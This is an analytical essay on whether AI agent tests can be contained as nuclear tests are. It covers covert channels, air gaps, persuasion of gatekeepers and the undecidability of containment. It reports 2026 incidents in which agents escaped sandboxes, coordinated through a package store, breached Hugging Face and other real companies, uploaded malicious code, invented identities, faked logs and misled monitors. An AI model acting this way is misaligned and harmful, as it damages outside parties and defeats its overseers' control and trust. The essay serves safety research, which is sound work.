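This system provides good assurance against attackers who fit a particular description, but it does not provide a bound, and the description has changed. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that in the 1990s the guards had to defeat a single team of three, helped by one insider who supplied information but took no part in the assault. After September 2001 the NRC decided that this was not enough. If attackers did defeat the guards, the plant's inventory of radioactive material would still limit the harm, but the harm from an agent that gets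 out of its sandbox has no such limit.

The design basis threat also relies on knowing the range of human ability. The NRC could learn from hundreds of past attacks because future attackers will also be people, with similar bodies and weapons. A test of a new AI system is meant to measure the system's ability, so the testers would need to know the result beforehand to decide how strong the safeguards must be.

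Testers could estimate an agent's capabilities from earlier models and add a margin, as the planners of Castle Bravo did for its yield, but nobody has rules for agents like the known physics that limited the bomb. In Air and colleagues' self-replication experiment, the success rate rose more than tenfold between two Claude models released nine months apart. Safeguards chosen for the earlier model would soon have had to contain one much better at replicating itself.

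This reply is much weaker, though, for systems that are clearly less capable than their guards. A laboratory can hire specialists to attack its own sandbox, giving them the same access as the agent and more time. If the specialists are better than the agent at every relevant skill and still can't get out, the agent probably can't either. The laboratory only needs to know that the agent is less capable than the specialists, not exactly how capable it is. Earlier tests in harmless settings can often show this, at least if the agent isn't hiding what it can do.

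However, judging whether an agent is "weaker" than the specialists has to take into account persistence as well as skill. In the earlier example of a barrier with 1,000 independent routes, a specialist who recognises every open route but has time to check only 20 gets out about 2% of the time. An agent that checks all 1,000 but overlooks half of the open ones gets out about 39% of the time, even though the specialist is the better hacker by most measures. The comparison is therefore sound only if the specialists have enough people and time to search as widely as the agent, including any copies of it that run at once. Once the agent is better than the specialists at finding flaws, their failure to get out is no longer good evidence that it would fail too.

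## Can a computer running an AI system be sealed off?

An agent looking for a way out can use only those that exist, so an obvious defence is to remove them. Testers could put the agent's computer in a locked room and connect it to nothing. Reactor engineers could also use distance and shielding, but neither protects against software as it does against radiation.

### Distance and shielding

Distance hardly matters on a network. A signal in an optical fibre gets halfway round the world in about a tenth of a second, and equipment along the way restores it, so the message arrives unchanged. Doubling the distance from the example reactor cut the dose to about a third, but doubling the distance to a server does not weaken a command sent to it. Information also doesn't decay with time, so a stolen password works until somebody changes it.

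Each equal thickness of physical shielding cuts radiation by roughly the same proportion. If ten centimetres of a material let through a tenth of the radiation, the next ten let through roughly a tenth of what remains, so a builder who is unsure can add more. Software is usually contained in a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach. A sandbox either blocks a given action or allows it, so applying the same restrictions twice stops nothing that got through the first time. Adding different restrictions may well help, but nobody can say beforehand by what factor.

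### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have worked on sealing programs in for more than fifty years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data back to its own owner. He wanted a method that would work for any program. In that respect he was looking for a bound, because the customer would not have to predict what the program would do.

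A program can leak data in obvious ways, such as writing it to a file that the owner can open later. It can also encode a few bits of information in the amount of the bill for running it, which the owner has to see. Or it can work the computer harder at some moments than at others, and another program on the same machine can detect the slowdown. Lampson called routes like this last one, which nobody intended for passing information, *covert channels*.

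He pointed out that a covert channel can carry a message reliably however faint it is, provided that the effect is not zero. Suppose an observer guesses each signal correctly 51% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. If p is the probability of a correct guess, the channel can carry

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits per signal. For p = 0.51 this is about 0.0003, so one reliable bit takes roughly 3,500 signals. At one signal a second, a 128-bit encryption key would get out in about five days.

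A totally isolated program, which never calls on any other program, cannot leak, but Lampson thought this rule "quite impractical" because even reading a file or sharing the processor involves the operating system. He therefore suggested letting the program call on others only if they are either confined themselves or trusted not to leak. Designers of the trusted programs then have to list every channel through them and block each one, and Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

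In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents reached the open Internet. OpenAI had left them only one way onto the network, a trusted program for fetching software packages, and they got out through previously unknown flaws in it.

Lampson's remedy for the remaining channels was to let the customer decide what goes into them. The two sides can agree on the bill in advance, and the operating system can hide changes in the workload by slowing the program down or adding pointless work. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty". But he was judging computers that many customers shared. A laboratory can give a whole machine to one agent, so that no other program is running that could detect the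 slowdown, and it can tolerate a slow test.

A leak also needs a receiver. For Lampson, the receiver was the program's owner, who knew what to look for. A sealed AI may have no such accomplice, but another agent could be the receiver. Willison (2026), a software and AI blogger, quotes a passage in which Green describes agents in separate sandboxes leaving each other instructions in a shared store of software packages. The instructions changed what the other agents did. Lampson thought designers could block shared storage fairly easily once they had recognised it as a channel, but that recognising all of it was hard.

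### The missing leak rate

Lampson also suggested that a customer who can tolerate some leakage could take the less demanding option of limiting how many bits per second the covert channels carry. This limit is the closest equivalent in computing to a reactor building's leak rate. But the harm done by leaked bits is not proportional to their number, as the radiation dose from a reactor building is to the size of its leak.

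The table shows how long some messages would take at one bit a second, which is extremely slow by the standards of a network.

| Message | Size | Time at one bit a second |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or a no | 1 bit | 1 second |
| An encryption key | 128 bits | About 2 minutes |
| A page of text | About 24,000 bits | About 7 hours |
| The larger Qwen model that copied itself | About 119 gigabytes | About 30,000 years |

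A limit on channel capacity is therefore an excellent defence against an agent copying its own weights out, but a poor one against a short message. If the operators made the channel a thousand times slower, the key would still get out in about a day and a half. The effect of a page of text depends on its content and on who acts on it, and no instrument measures that.

Testers might try to measure how secure a sandbox is. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder argues that until recently nobody could say precisely how good a sandbox was. He describes a scheme from March 2026 that scores seven layers of a sandbox from 0 to 4, including its network boundary and its handling of passwords. A layer scores 0 if nothing enforces its limits, 1 if the program inside can ignore them, and 3 if the core of the operating system enforces them and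 nobody can undo them while the program runs.

Grades like these describe how a sandbox is built and could help a laboratory avoid a bad one, but they don't measure what gets through the barrier. Two sandboxes with the same grades may have different undiscovered flaws, and nobody can calculate from a grade how much harm could occur outside.

### What an air gap removes

An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside. With an air gap, the agent can't break into distant machines, rent extra computing power or copy itself across the Internet, and nobody outside can send it instructions. Anything that leaves has to be carried out on a storage device, on paper or in somebody's head. All of these are slow, and guards can inspect the devices and paper, so people have more time to respond than they would have with a network connection.

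Even a computer with no network connection isn't completely isolated. People have to bring in the model, the tasks and any software updates, and take out the results, and each transfer is a channel. The computer also draws power, makes noise and gives off heat, and Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, counts side effects of this kind among the possible covert channels. These signals matter only if something nearby can pick them up. Unlike messages on a network, they fade with distance, so a remote site or a shielded room would help.

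A stricter arrangement lets data pass in only one direction. A security expert told The Stack that high-security tests commonly put a sandbox behind a "hardware data diode", a device that physically enforces this. Testers get no results through a diode that only lets data in. If it only lets data out, they can read the results, and the agent gets no replies over that link, so it can't adjust its next message to their reaction. The results can still influence the people who read them.

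### People as a channel

Someone who reads a sealed machine's output can do things the machine can't, including unsealing it. Starting in 2002, Yudkowsky explored this in a few informal experiments, playing a confined AI and talking by text with volunteers who played the gatekeeper and expected to keep him in. Some let him out and others refused. He has never published the transcripts, so others can't check which arguments worked or whether they would work on another person. The experiments suggest that people can overestimate their ability to resist persuasion, but they can't show how often trained staff would give in, particularly with something real at stake.

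An AI can affect the outside world without asking anyone to let it out. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considered an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. If a laboratory asks an oracle to design a drug and then makes the drug, the oracle has affected the world through its answer. The gatekeeper has broken no rule, because the laboratory asked for the design in order to use it.

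*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions Yampolskiy's proposal to limit a superintelligent system to answering yes or no. This would leave much less room for manipulation, since a single word can't flatter or threaten anybody, but it would also make the system much less useful.

The evidence on persuasion has grown stronger since those debates. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A gatekeeper's skill at arguing may therefore not protect him. But people are free to donate, whereas a trained gatekeeper has a rule to follow, knows that the system may try to manipulate him, and may be unable to open anything without a colleague. The study doesn't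 show how well persuasion works under those conditions.

*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's account of one real case in which an agent invented online identities to press a volunteer project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. This is mildly encouraging, but an agent on the open Internet can approach many maintainers and needs only one to agree.

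The operators of a sealed laboratory can rotate the staff who talk to the system, keep conversations short, and make sure that nobody who reads its output can unseal the computer. These precautions seem likely to help a lot against a system that tries to persuade people to release it, but they help much less against an answer that is harmful when people use it as intended.

### What the undecidability proof shows

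Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best human minds, is impossible in principle. Their proof relies on the *halting problem*, the problem of telling from a program and its input whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can get this right for every program. The new proof shows that a perfect detector of harm would also solve the halting problem:

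1. Suppose that a procedure Harm(R, D) always says correctly whether program R, given input D, will harm people.
2. Take any program T with any input I, where T only computes and affects nothing outside. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T stops. So it harms people if T halts, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T halts.
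5. No procedure can do that for every T, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to AI by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. They conclude that no single procedure can solve every case of the containment problem.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a method that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, compares this result with the fact that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Mathematicians can still prove particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have proved that much larger programs, including an operating system, do what their designers specified.

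Predicting whether a program will ever stop is still difficult in practice. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of Turing machines, very simple abstract computers. One with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops, and in 2021 nobody could prove whether about 40 others of that size would ever stop. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases in 2024, after mathematicians had spent decades on these programs, which are far smaller than any AI model.

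CSER also suggests that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This is a good answer to the theorem, but many of today's agents are designed to run them. An agent with a command line can write and run any program.

Alfonseca and colleagues say that anyone judging whether a machine is harmful must accept some error, however small. They don't say the errors have to be dangerous. Suppose a checker approves only programs it can prove harmless within an hour and blocks the rest. If its proofs are correct, it never approves a harmful program, though it will block many harmless ones.

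A box with no way out is an extreme version of that checker, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The paper defines a machine as "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. The second condition causes the difficulty, because meeting it requires telling harmful actions from harmless ones. A sealed box blocks all actions, so nobody has to sort them. Its operators also don't need to know whether the program inside would ever stop, since they can switch the power off after an hour.

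In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider draws a stronger conclusion from the proof and calls the containment problem "fundamentally unsolvable". But Haider's standard is complete control, which includes fully predicting what the AI will do. The BORAX-I test was bounded even though its crew could not have met that standard. The theorem matters more after the test, when somebody has to decide whether to let the system out. Alfonseca and colleagues begin from that situation, imagining that experts test the AI in a perfect container and asking whether they could then guarantee that it is harmless.

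### The case for a sealed machine

Intelligence helps a system choose among the actions open to it. If none of those actions affects anything outside the computer, choosing better makes no difference. In the notation of the opening section, H(b) = 0 for every b in B, however large B is. Even a superintelligence would be harmless to the outside world if it ran on a computer whose output nobody read and that was connected to nothing.

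The operators also decide what the agent knows, how long it runs and what hardware it has, and that hardware stays fixed while the computer is sealed. They can restore the agent to a saved state after every run, so that it never remembers which routes it has tried, while they keep full records of what it did. Similarly, Lampson's first requirement was that a confined program should keep no memory from one use to the next. Resetting the agent would remove much of the advantage that persistence gave it in the example with 1,000 routes, because it would have to start the search again on each run.

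The escapes of 2026, which people who doubt containment often cite, are weak evidence against a well-built box. Joshua Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, told ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew such escapes could happen and had not taken basic measures against them. Coder's chief executive likewise thinks a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. Each of them has a company in the business, but the argument doesn't depend on their opinions, because an escape through a network connection shows little about a machine that has none. Designs may also improve, since James Mickens of Harvard told Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that his group had published work on software and hardware to make escape harder.

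In principle, a sealed computer can bound the effects of an AI test as well as any containment in nuclear engineering, but nobody would learn anything from the test.

### A test has to let something out

Finding out whether the agent did one particular thing takes at least one bit of output. Most testers want far more, such as a log of every command and some idea of why the agent gave it.

A very small output can still be safe. Suppose the testers write down beforehand what they will do in response to each possible result, and then keep to the list. With k bits there are 2^k possible results. If hᵢ is the harm that would follow from the response to result i, the harm through this channel is at most

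max(h₁, h₂, …, h_N), where N = 2^k.

If the agent can output only one bit, the testers need just two responses, perhaps deleting the model or keeping it locked away for the next test, and people can examine both in advance. Ten bits require 1,024 responses, which is laborious but possible. A page of text has about 2^24,000 possible versions, too many for anyone to list a response to each. Keeping the output short enough to list every response therefore bounds the test's effects, however clever the agent is, as long as the barriers hold and the testers stick to their list.

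But a one-bit answer is useful only if it means what the testers think it means. An agent that wants to look safe can behave well during the test, so the answer will be "no attempt to escape" even if it would have tried to escape elsewhere. To find out why it behaved well, the testers need to see more of its work, and then their list of responses becomes impossibly long again.

Sealing the machine also changes what the test measures, because it removes the real tools, networks and people that an integral test needs. Testers can supply imitations, but as Soares and Yudkowsky argued, that works only for agents weak enough to be fooled. Alfonseca and colleagues note more generally that the most secure container could make the AI useless, defeating the purpose of building it.

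Sealed tests are becoming less like real use. In *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), Anthropic reported that it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, access it would have refused outright a year earlier. It wrote that failures had become less likely but that the possible damage from one "only grows" with capability and access, while the losses from not using the agents were growing too. A sealed test would leave out the access that now makes such a system both useful and dangerous.

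## What happened when AI agents were tested behind software barriers in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that AI agents had acted against outsiders during cybersecurity tests. None had fully isolated its agents. OpenAI's agents had a restricted route to software packages, a mix-up had left Anthropic's agents connected to the Internet, and AISI had given its agents Internet access on purpose. All three had also switched off the filters that normally stop customers from using these models for hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

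### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident involved ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that OpenAI was using to test its models. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string, called a *flag*, as proof. OpenAI described the set-up in a technical report that August. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct Internet connection, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. The agents could install software only from the shared package store mentioned earlier.

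This began two months earlier, while OpenAI was training models on other tasks. On 8 May an agent was filling in a spreadsheet that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to reach the Internet through the package store and failed, but the attempt left a file in the store. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note there asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some of them had used a flaw in the store to reach the Internet, partly by using information from the notes.

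People at OpenAI saw some of this as it happened. Around 26 May, one team noticed the message board and some forbidden Internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning on the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before, but OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had overloaded the store and taken it offline. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

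OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight, agents were on the Internet again. That evening an agent with an impossible task started a new message board, using the names of folders in the store as messages. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents were posting.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended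 to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with safeguards.

On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and posted them to the board. The next day agents combined stolen credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several clusters of computers. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 workers, the units that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

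Agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems, and by 19 July they controlled a cluster in its cloud. OpenAI found no effect on customer data. One of these agents, running on a different model, regained administrator access to the store by using key material that earlier agents had left behind. Resetting an agent after each run is therefore much less useful if the agent can leave behind something that later agents can use.

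### What the agents were after

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks online. Fortune (2026) gives a similar explanation but suggests that the agents may not have thought of it as cheating. METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

METR found evidence that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But after reading the paper on ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would check the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Many had tasks in which that flaw could not produce the flag. They hoped that records of other runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how to fool the scorer.

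METR's account seems to explain the attack on 11 July better than OpenAI's, because an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. OpenAI's account may fit the beginning, when agents were asking one another for public material about the tests. METR's work also has weaknesses. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

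METR read the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, and found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. This makes Fortune's suggestion that the agents did not see their work as cheating harder to defend. They joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and they tended to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were still active, more than 90% took part.

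The agents were trying to fool a check that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test did not include any check on how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated. One of the leading agents also hoped that Hugging Face's computers were running the programs that ExploitGym had told the agents to attack. It apparently lost interest when the others found no sign of this. Knowing exactly which outside systems could help an agent would not have been enough to predict which systems it would attack, because that also depended on its mistaken beliefs.

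### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, Anthropic began checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the Internet, and found three incidents, all in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude had to retrieve a flag from another machine on a simulated network. Its instructions said that it had no Internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

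In one test, the fictional company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target in four runs, so it attacked the real company. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it also deleted records.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 read a setup guide that told a fictional company's employees to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there, and tried to find money for a phone number before settling on a free email service. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude had not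 known this company existed, but it used the company's leaked credentials to get into one of its databases.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

Anthropic missed a fourth case in its first review. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic staff found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, after failing to abort its task. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

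In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because Claude had been told that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic has since partly withdrawn this explanation. It restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the Internet was real hardly changed what the model did, although it made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might cause real harm. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to believe the systems were real.

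The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. They found that the unreleased model may have stopped by luck, since it went on attacking in most of their reruns. Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew its target was a real company but assumed the attack was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

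So the false instruction explains only part of what happened. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. That is very probably right, but the models may still have behaved badly.

### Internet access left on at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents Internet access so they could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it too. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it.

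Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most came from a sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which invented identities to get malicious code into a volunteer project. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also sent files to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run them.

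An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. These agents shared no package store, so they coordinated through a public website.

AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, although some had limited effects outside the test. A volunteer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

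In some runs, incorrect instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. Out-Law reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the Internet. AISI had previously been unsure whether models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

### How long the testers took to find out

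The table shows how long the agents had been acting against outsiders before the testers knew.

| Tests | Agents' actions began | Testers found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months |
| Anthropic, earliest of the other three | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
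| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

No monitor built to watch the agents as they worked raised an alarm. AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Anthropic found its cases by reading old records, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

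OpenAI learned of the break-in partly by chance. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alarm flagged agents' activity inside OpenAI. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken those credentials.

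OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Such an alert might not have prevented the break-in, because the alarm of 27 June also reached the right people and they let the run continue. The earlier calculation with 1,000 routes assumed that operators who notice an attempt will stop the test.

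Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested a new monitor of this kind on its own incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

The records may be unreliable. Agents on the OpenAI message board aimed to hide their shortcuts from the scorer, and some learned to make one command appear in the record while a different one ran. METR found faked results in about 7% of the records it examined, all small, obvious trials. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Neither organization found much sign that the agents were trying to deceive people rather than the automatic scorer, but a technique that fools a scorer might also fool a person who relies on the same record.

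### Bad barriers or persistent search?

Many security specialists would say that the barriers were simply poor. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, said the Hugging Face break-in was more about containment than about the attacker, and drew the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure. A lot of evidence supports this view. Anthropic's agents went through an open connection and then used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for a shared store.

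The events of early July are harder to explain in this way. After the first compromise, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had attacked the package store. They withdrew the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable routes and limited what agents could ask the store to do. Agents got out again within a day of the restart and soon found another previously unknown flaw, as would be expected of a hazard that searches for routes. They also had a new way to leave messages.

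OpenAI's analysis suggests how its research model became so persistent. During training, one agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular time stamp, but the site had no way to set one. The agent explored its surroundings, found that it could take full control of the machine, changed the time that way, and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the model's training runs. That fits the argument that training on hard tasks favours a general habit of getting around obstacles.

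Impossible tasks led agents to use the message board. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. Better test design would remove many of these tasks, but testers have to include some that a model cannot do if they want to find the limit of its ability.

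Both explanations are partly right. Better practice would probably have prevented every one of these incidents, including the second escape at OpenAI, if the company had removed the package store, as it later did, instead of repairing it. But a better barrier would still have had flaws, and the agents would have had the same reasons to look for them. AISI had judged open Internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, but the access became more dangerous as the agents improved, and AISI admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

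These incidents don't show how well a very strong barrier would work, because none of the agents faced one. Only OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier to reach the Internet, and they did so both before and after the repair. Anthropic's figures don't give a rate of escape either. Its first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, but the total counts runs in which Claude *could* have had Internet access, and in many of them it may have had none.

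### Why the harm stayed small

The known damage consists of stolen credentials and data, some deleted records, and a lot of cleanup work. None of the reports shows that any of these models was in the critical regime.

The harm was limited mostly because the agents happened to be trying to finish their tasks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic found evidence that they had wider aims. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. PyPI's automatic defences removed the malicious package after about an hour.

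Luck may have helped too. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment. All eleven main coordinators that METR identified were gone by early that morning. METR does not know why the agents stopped, but it suspects that an outside process killed them, because they had not been discussing their budgets running out. Hugging Face did not lock out the remaining agents until the next day.

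The agent tests had no bound on damage like the one BORAX-I's small inventory provided. Nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI could have worked out beforehand how much damage their agents might do, because that depended on which outsiders had exposed passwords or installed a new package that day.

The incidents are also limited as evidence because the tests were unlike ordinary use. The models had been told to hack, with some of their usual safeguards removed. In preliminary experiments after the largest incident, OpenAI found that its agents attacked systems outside their task less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often deployed agents do such things, but more informative about testing, where developers remove safeguards deliberately. Out-Law also mentions commentators who suspected a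 publicity stunt, though this is hard to believe of the largest incident, since Hugging Face reported an attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

### Are newer models less willing to cross a boundary?

In one experiment to measure how readily its models break out, Anthropic recreated a misconfigured test whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models always said beforehand that they believed, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

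A later test, Siren, produced lower rates. Infocity, a Russian-language technology site, reports that Anthropic built 26 sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses and put something tempting, such as a file of passwords, just outside each one. Anthropic gave the models tasks that nudged them towards the boundary but didn't give them permission to cross it. The sandboxes ran inside a second environment with no network connection. Mythos 5 crossed the boundary in 25.8% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the newest models, Claude 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, in between 0.6% and 1.6%. Explicitly telling the models to stay inside also sharply reduced the number of attempts.

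If these figures are right, training has made a large difference in a short time. Infocity adds that Claude behaved more responsibly when it believed the work was real. If so, the test may overstate the danger. But Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to know what a model believes is real, since its stated beliefs poorly predicted its behavior.

Low rates also matter less when there are many agents. If 1,200 agents each had a 0.6 to 1.6% chance of crossing a boundary, on average 7 to 19 of them would cross it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and a single agent's message started the board that hundreds of others joined. A lower rate makes a harmful test less likely, but it doesn't limit what happens when an agent does get out.

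## Is there any equivalent of an exclusion zone for AI?

An exclusion area protects people even if the engineers have misunderstood the reactor inside it. Since July 2026, AI companies have introduced several measures that they hope will limit the harm from a misbehaving agent, and others have proposed more. The main ones are cutting agents off from the Internet, building special hardware, stopping agents quickly, capping their capability, and strengthening the systems they might attack. To work like an exclusion area, a measure would have to supply at least one of the four conditions for a bound and be checkable before the test.

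### Training without the Internet

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without access to the live Internet. *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes the company as saying that models can still learn to browse, search and use applications in an "offline world" of saved web pages. On 20 September, a model found a way out through an error in the settings of DNS, the system that looks up website addresses. OpenAI paused training, strengthened the isolation and resumed on 1 October. When it announced the policy later in October, Anthropic had been restricting Internet access for its newer models for two weeks.

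OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists three layers of isolation. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines (simulated computers) separate its programs from the real computer, and network controls cut the whole cluster off from the Internet. According to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI wants the boundary to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", which is the right standard because an AI agent can search for a way out.

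OpenAI tested the boundary by having teams of agents attack it with its best models for hacking. The agents found no route to the Internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors, but they found previously unknown software flaws and ways out of the virtual machines. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that separated agents could also exchange messages by changing data in a processor's cache (a small, fast memory) and timing how long it took to load. Lampson described covert channels of this general kind in 1973.

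The isolation is also not a complete air gap, because OpenAI kept some connections for measuring performance, logging and checking identities. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company's finding that "almost every one of these services" had flaws that gave the agents limited Internet access. OpenAI then fixed the software and tightened the network restrictions.

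A connection can do more than its owner intended even when nothing is broken. One of Anthropic's products let Claude contact only approved addresses, including the company's own. Outsiders reported that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the approved list.

OpenAI could go further and air-gap its data centres. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune this would require stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and he questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* also cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who says sandboxing is harder than it sounds but tractable. Even without a full air gap, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research.

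Adler's objection is a good one for everyday research, in which thousands of people keep changing the training environments, but it is weaker for a single test of an unusually dangerous model, which needs far fewer people. Argonne and Los Alamos sent their staff to the desert for individual reactor and weapon tests.

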